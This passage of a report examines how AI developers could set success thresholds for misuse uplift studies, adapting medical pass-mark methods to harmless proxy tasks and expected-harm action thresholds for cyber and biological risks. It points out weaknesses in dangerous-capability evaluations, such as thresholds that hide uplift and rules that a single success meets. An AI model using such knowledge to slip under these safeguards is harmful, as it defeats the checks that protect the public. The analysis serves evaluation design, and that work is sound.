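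For virus production, such a graph could show, for each amount of virus, the share of each group that produced at least that much. Readers could compare the groups at both the original criterion and the lower one, or at another amount they considered more relevant to the threat. The graph would be less informative for a study as small as the Los Alamos pilot, where each person would move a group's curve by 20 percentage points.

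## Could examination methods justify a success threshold for simulated misuse?

A graph of results at every threshold does not show which attempts would work. Examination methods might help identify those attempts, and at least one AI benchmark already cites these methods. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical language models, physicians answered 285 cases. Other physicians scored the answers with the benchmark's rubrics, and the rounded average, 10, became the main threshold for the models.

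The paper cites the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods, but its threshold is the average of a competent group, as in proficiency-based progression. The researchers say that this threshold, 10, is not a "universal clinical safety threshold".

An uplift study needs a threshold that separates attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. The applications to misuse tasks below are inferences from how the methods work in medicine, except where a source is named.

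### Angoff and chains of necessary steps

Angoff judges would need an agreed description of a barely sufficient attempt, one that gets just enough right to work. If the proxy task is to make harmless bacteria produce a coloured protein, such an attempt might produce only a little protein, but enough for a standard instrument to detect.

Suppose also that the task has six steps, and the judges think a barely skilled person has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one. The Angoff method adds these chances to get a pass mark of 4.8, so completing five steps would count as success. But if all six steps are necessary, someone who completes only five has produced nothing. If the steps are independent, a barely skilled person has a 66 per cent chance of completing at least five but only a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of completing all six, so three in five of the successes recorded for such people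 would be failures.

This error would also hide much of AI's effect. If AI raised the chance of success at each step to 90 per cent, the share of people completing all six would double, from 26 to 53 per cent. The share completing at least five would rise only from 66 to 89 per cent.

The judges could instead multiply their estimates, provided they estimate the chance of completing each step for someone who has completed the earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues similarly told their experts to rate each stage of a plan as if the previous stages had succeeded. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that multiplying such conditional probabilities is exact, even if the same skill helps with several steps.

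Multiplying the average success rates for each step does not give the exact completion rate when participants differ in skill. If half the participants have a 95 per cent chance at every step and the other half 65 per cent, the average is still 80 per cent, but about 41 per cent of participants would complete all six steps. Those who pass the early steps are mostly the skilled ones, so they do better than average on the later steps.

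Some steps also have alternative routes. If a person can try two independent routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of completing that step is 75 per cent. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model with only one route underestimates the overall chance of success. Similarly, an examiner whose checklist has only one route would fail a working attempt that used the other.

Even a correct product is only a forecast of how often people will succeed, and virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial were far too high. When every step in a chain is necessary, the success threshold is completing all of them, even if the judges expect few people to do so. Angoff judges would be more useful for deciding what counts as completing a step, such as how much protein is enough.

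### Borderline regression on written plans

To use borderline regression, researchers would need a rubric score for each plan and an expert's overall verdict on whether the plan would work. Gupta and colleagues collected similar data from at least two technical and two operational experts for each plan. They brought in another expert when two ratings differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or when two likelihood estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

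Suppose experts give verdicts of 0 for unworkable, 1 for barely workable and 2 for clearly workable, and the regression line is 40 + 18 × verdict. The success threshold is the line's value at a verdict of 1, which is 40 + 18 = 58.

In most OSCEs, a weak correlation between ratings and scores raises the pass mark, because the average candidate is better than borderline. In a misuse study, the average plan is probably worse than borderline, so a weak correlation would lower the threshold. If the average verdict in the example were 0.4, the average score would be 47.2. Halving the correlation would halve the slope and lower the threshold from 58 to 52.6, so more unworkable plans would count as successes.

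If no plan is even barely workable, the researchers would have to extend the line beyond their data. They could add better plans written by experts, but for a real weapon this would mean commissioning the documents they want to keep out of circulation. They could safely add expert plans if the task were a harmless proxy.

One group of experts should give the scores and another the verdicts, to avoid the bias that *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* acknowledges when one person gives both. The experts within each group would also need to agree closely. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether an AI system is deployed. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. As with Angoff judges, however, agreement would not show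 that the experts were right.

The Body of Work method, which Zieky and Perie describe for essays and similar work, would let experts spend less time on misuse plans that obviously fail. After some training, judges sort about 30 complete pieces of work into levels without seeing the scores. The organisers then find the range of scores where the judges disagree and have them sort another 20 to 30 pieces from that range.

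All these verdicts are predictions. Gupta and colleagues describe their experts' assessments as "necessarily projective", since nobody could carry out the plans. But if the task is harmless, laboratory staff can follow the plans and see which ones work.

### Contrasting groups on a harmless task

Researchers could give the proxy task to trained and untrained people working without AI, and set the threshold where the two groups' score curves cross. Zieky and Perie suggest aiming for at least 100 people in each group. A hands-on study of that size would be expensive, since it would need more participants than the Active Site trial, which had 153.

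It would also address a slightly different question, because a beginner's attempt can work where a trained person's fails. The comparison would be more relevant to an action threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts.

To find out which attempts work, researchers can group them by outcome instead of by the person's training. Suppose participants write protocols for the coloured-protein task, and graders score them. Staff who don't know the scores then follow 40 of the protocols exactly, ten from each band of scores:

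| Protocol score | Protocols followed | Protocols that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| 50 to 59 | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| 60 to 69 | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| 70 to 79 | 10 | 9 (90%) |

A straight line between the midpoints of the second and third bands reaches 50 per cent at a score of about 61. This threshold applies only to written protocols. In a hands-on trial, researchers can measure the protein directly, so they don't need a score to judge whether an attempt worked.

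The result may also not carry over to a more dangerous task with different steps. A rubric that predicts success in making a coloured protein might not cover the hardest steps in producing a virus. The method would therefore be most convincing when the proxy task closely resembles the harmful one, but researchers can't make the proxy so similar that it becomes dangerous itself.

### Steps that nothing can offset

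The Patient Safety method could deal with the chain-of-steps problem directly. Judges would list the essential steps, and an attempt would fail if it missed any of them, however good the rest was. Anthropic's rubric of 18 critical failures for virus protocols works similarly.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule in a test of how well people work with AI. A serious failure limits the result, however good the rest of the work is. To keep the list of serious failures from growing arbitrarily, it includes only errors that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. That condition makes sense for judging an employee but not for a misuse task. Experts can also make mistakes that ruin an experiment, and the attempt still fails when they do.

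Judges can also call too many steps essential. *Mastery Learning Ensures Correct Personal Protective Equipment Use in Simulated Clinical Encounters* describes a 21-item checklist on which judges considered 19 items critical for safety. Adding the requirement for the other two items brought the pass mark to 100 per cent. Before training, the 117 physicians scored 73 per cent on average, but only three reached the pass mark.

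For protective equipment, such a strict rule mainly means extra practice. In a misuse study, it could count workable attempts as failures. With a harmless proxy task, staff could check the list by repeating the procedure and leaving out one step at a time. If the bacteria still reliably produce the protein without a step, that step is not essential.

Researchers also need to decide when a mistake should end an attempt. In a surgical test described in *Development and Evaluation of a Proficiency-based and Simulation-based Surgical Skills Training*, students fail immediately if they make a critical error. But someone working alone in a laboratory may notice a mistake and start again. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend measuring recovery from failure separately from planning and physical work. A study that stopped people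 at their first critical error would miss any help AI could give them in recovering.

### What an examination has that a misuse study lacks

Medical schools can follow candidates into practice and find out whether those who passed treat patients safely. This follow-up is the main source of Kane's external evidence, but researchers who simulate misuse cannot observe whether people who succeeded on a proxy task would succeed at the real act. They have to argue from the similarity between the tasks instead.

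Caban describes a rough way to think about such gaps, which is to multiply the shares of valid information that each stage retains. If the tasks, the simulated setting and the grading retain 70, 80 and 75 per cent respectively, only 42 per cent is left. Nobody can measure these percentages precisely for a misuse study, and Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound. But it illustrates why a carefully chosen threshold can't compensate for a poor proxy task.

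Qualified judges are scarce. Gupta and colleagues recruited 11 or 12 technical experts for each kind of weapon, about as many as a normal Angoff panel. If they had split these experts into separate panels for scores and verdicts, each panel would have had about six members, and the standard error of its average would have been about 1.4 times as large.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the judges' work. According to Peh and colleagues, secure testing programmes publish their frameworks, specifications and validity evidence, but not the live questions or answer keys. AI developers could likewise publish how they chose a threshold without publishing the task. Zieky and Perie write that if judges may not see a test before candidates take it, they can set the pass mark on another version, provided the organisers can statistically link the two versions' scores. This would be difficult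 with a dangerous task and its harmless proxy, since nobody can collect scores on both.

Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. An attacker who succeeds by luck does as much harm as one who succeeds by skill, whereas a trainee in mastery learning who eventually passes by luck still lacks the skill.

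### The costs of error are reversed

In licensing, a pass mark that is too low lets unsafe people practise, so cautious organisers raise it, as the GMC does for PLAB 2. In a misuse study, a success threshold that is too high can hide danger by counting workable attempts as failures. A threshold that is too low produces false alarms, which may lead a developer to restrict useful research.

Caution therefore seems to call for a lower threshold. Zieky and Perie make a similar suggestion for tests that decide whether students receive expensive remedial training, where failing a qualified student may be the more serious error. If calling a workable attempt a failure is m times as bad as the opposite error, total harm is lowest when the threshold is set at the score where the share of workable attempts is 1/(1 + m). When m is 4, that share is 20 per cent, and the threshold in the coloured-protein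 example would fall from about 61 to about 50.

However, lowering the threshold can also hide danger, because an uplift study compares two groups. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts would work without AI and 10 per cent with it, and graders make errors at the same rate in both groups:

| Threshold | Workable attempts counted as successes | Unworkable attempts counted as successes | Measured success without AI | Measured success with AI | Ratio |
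|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Too high | 50% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.00 |
| Too low | 100% | 20% | 24% | 28% | 1.17 |

The high threshold misses half of the workable attempts, which would mislead a developer who looks only at the number of successes, but it leaves the ratio unchanged. The low threshold counts all of the workable attempts but adds so many false successes that AI appears to make little difference, which would mislead a developer who looks only at the ratio.

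For this reason, the success threshold should separate workable from unworkable attempts as accurately as possible. Developers can be cautious when they set the action threshold, for example by strengthening safeguards even if the estimated uplift is small or uncertain. They can also report results using a lower success threshold.

### Action thresholds based on expected harm

Even a perfect success threshold would not show how much uplift is too much. Anterola and colleagues propose basing that decision on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

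expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. An uplift study can help estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the number of attempts and the harm from each success have to come from other sources.

Suppose criminals attempt a kind of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If society is willing to accept another $10 million and AI doesn't change the number of attempts, the success rate can rise to 3 per cent. But if AI leads criminals to make 1,500 attempts, a success rate of 2 per cent produces $30 million of harm, so no uplift in the success rate is acceptable. The same result in an uplift study could therefore justify different decisions, depending on how AI changes the number of attempts.

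Anterola and colleagues applied the approach to cyberattacks. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this down to $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access.

These figures are very uncertain. The researchers started from $500 billion of cyber harm a year without AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose many of the other inputs themselves. They left out any benefit from using AI to defend against attacks. The Californian figure applies to a single incident, whereas their estimate adds up many small crimes over a year.

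Their proposed action threshold for cyberattacks does not depend on these sums. It would require a developer to strengthen safeguards once a model completed the AI Security Institute's full 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The computing budget would be fixed and the number of attempts chosen in advance. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts in a more recent evaluation, up from three in the April 2026 results.

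To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the exact interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which they do not specify. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would have a 40 per cent chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 79 per cent chance in 30.

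### Why the biological evidence is too thin

Anterola and colleagues did not set an action threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no useful record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against real outcomes.

The researchers also found no biological evaluation that covered the whole process, had been validated across companies and was still hard enough to distinguish between models. The evaluations they reviewed mostly measured knowledge and planning. They had much less evidence about the stages they consider the main obstacles, which require materials, equipment and practical skill. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has helped more with digital tasks than with laboratory work, and warn against directly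 comparing uplift estimates from such different studies.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe a threshold that could apply once better estimates exist. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulated scenarios. Developers would strengthen safeguards if the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it exceeded a preregistered value, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the scenarios. Read literally, this rule is cautious, because developers would act even if only just over 10 per cent of the scenarios gave a ratio above 2.

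The figure of 2 comes from Anthropic's threshold for the ratio of average protocol scores, which can differ from the ratio of success rates. If everyone's score rose from 30 to 60 and a workable protocol needed 70, the average would double but no one would succeed.

The uplift would also have to come mainly from the practical stages. Anterola and colleagues argue that better planning makes little difference while those stages remain very difficult. This is true of the absolute chance of success. If planning succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the practical work 1 per cent of the time, the overall chance is 0.4 per cent, and doubling the planning rate raises it only to 0.8 per cent. But that still doubles the expected harm, which might matter if a success could kill thousands of people. The expected-harm formula therefore does not imply the restriction to mainly practical uplift, which is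 a separate judgement.

Leaving the biological threshold unset was reasonable given this evidence. Developers have to decide about safeguards in the meantime, and they can do so without claiming to know the expected number of deaths.

### A specimen procedure

The following procedure for the coloured-protein task combines several of these methods to set and test a success threshold for written protocols before an uplift study begins. No source proposes the whole procedure.

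1. **Choose the panel.** The organisers recruit 12 people who have done or taught this kind of work and have no stake in whether the developer releases the model. Some should regularly teach beginners, since they know which mistakes are common and which ones people can fix. A separate group grades the protocols.

2. **Describe a barely sufficient attempt.** The panel might agree that a trained technician who follows the protocol should get a detectable amount of protein in at least half of all tries. The technician may look up how to use standard equipment, but may not correct a wrong step. The panel also agrees on how many times a participant may revise a protocol.

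3. **List the essential steps.** The panel identifies the steps that an attempt cannot do without, including any alternative routes. Laboratory staff test the list by leaving out one step at a time. A protocol succeeds under this rule if it contains every essential step in a workable form.

4. **Follow a sample of protocols.** People outside the main study write protocols, and the graders score them. The staff then follow 40 protocols spread across the range of scores, several times each, without knowing the scores. The organisers set a second threshold at the score where half of the protocols meet the panel's description.

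5. **Compare the two methods.** If the essential-step rule and the score threshold disagree about some of the 40 protocols, the panel examines those cases. A protocol that contains every essential step but fails in the laboratory may show that the list is incomplete. Averaging the two results would hide that problem.

6. **Estimate the errors.** If the results matched the earlier table and the organisers rounded the score threshold to 60, it would miss 4 of the 19 protocols that worked and count 5 of the 21 that did not. The share of working protocols it misses, 21 per cent, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 46 per cent. Before relying on the threshold, the organisers would need to test it on new protocols and calculate how such errors could change the measured uplift.

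7. **Test the model alone.** Staff paste the task into the model and submit its answer unchanged. Peh and colleagues recommend this for workplace tests, where they want to measure what the person contributes. They calculate that 29 failures in a row are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time. In a misuse study, frequent success by the model alone would itself be a warning, because people with no relevant skill could copy its answer.

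8. **Preregister the decisions.** The organisers publish the success threshold, the lower threshold they will also report, and the number of attempts allowed. The developer separately states what amount of uplift would lead to stronger safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes a useful example of how to interpret results. On an easy multiple-choice test, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence against a dangerous capability, while a higher score is only weak evidence for it and calls for further testing.

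9. **Arrange an outside review.** Reviewers with permission to see sensitive material check the tasks, the protocols and the panel's reasons. Everyone else can read about the procedure, the thresholds and the error rates. Zieky and Perie advise keeping records as though someone will later have to reconstruct and defend every part of the process.

Zieky and Perie distinguish the judges who recommend a pass mark from the policymakers who adopt it. A similar division would suit this procedure. Biologists can judge whether a protocol would work, but they have no special authority to decide how much more risk the public should accept. The people responsible for the release should set the action threshold, and do so before they know the results.

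New equipment could be a reason to change the success threshold. If a cheap kit made an essential step unnecessary, the panel would have to revise its list and the staff would have to retest the protocols. A more capable model would not be a reason, because the same protocol works or fails regardless of what wrote it.
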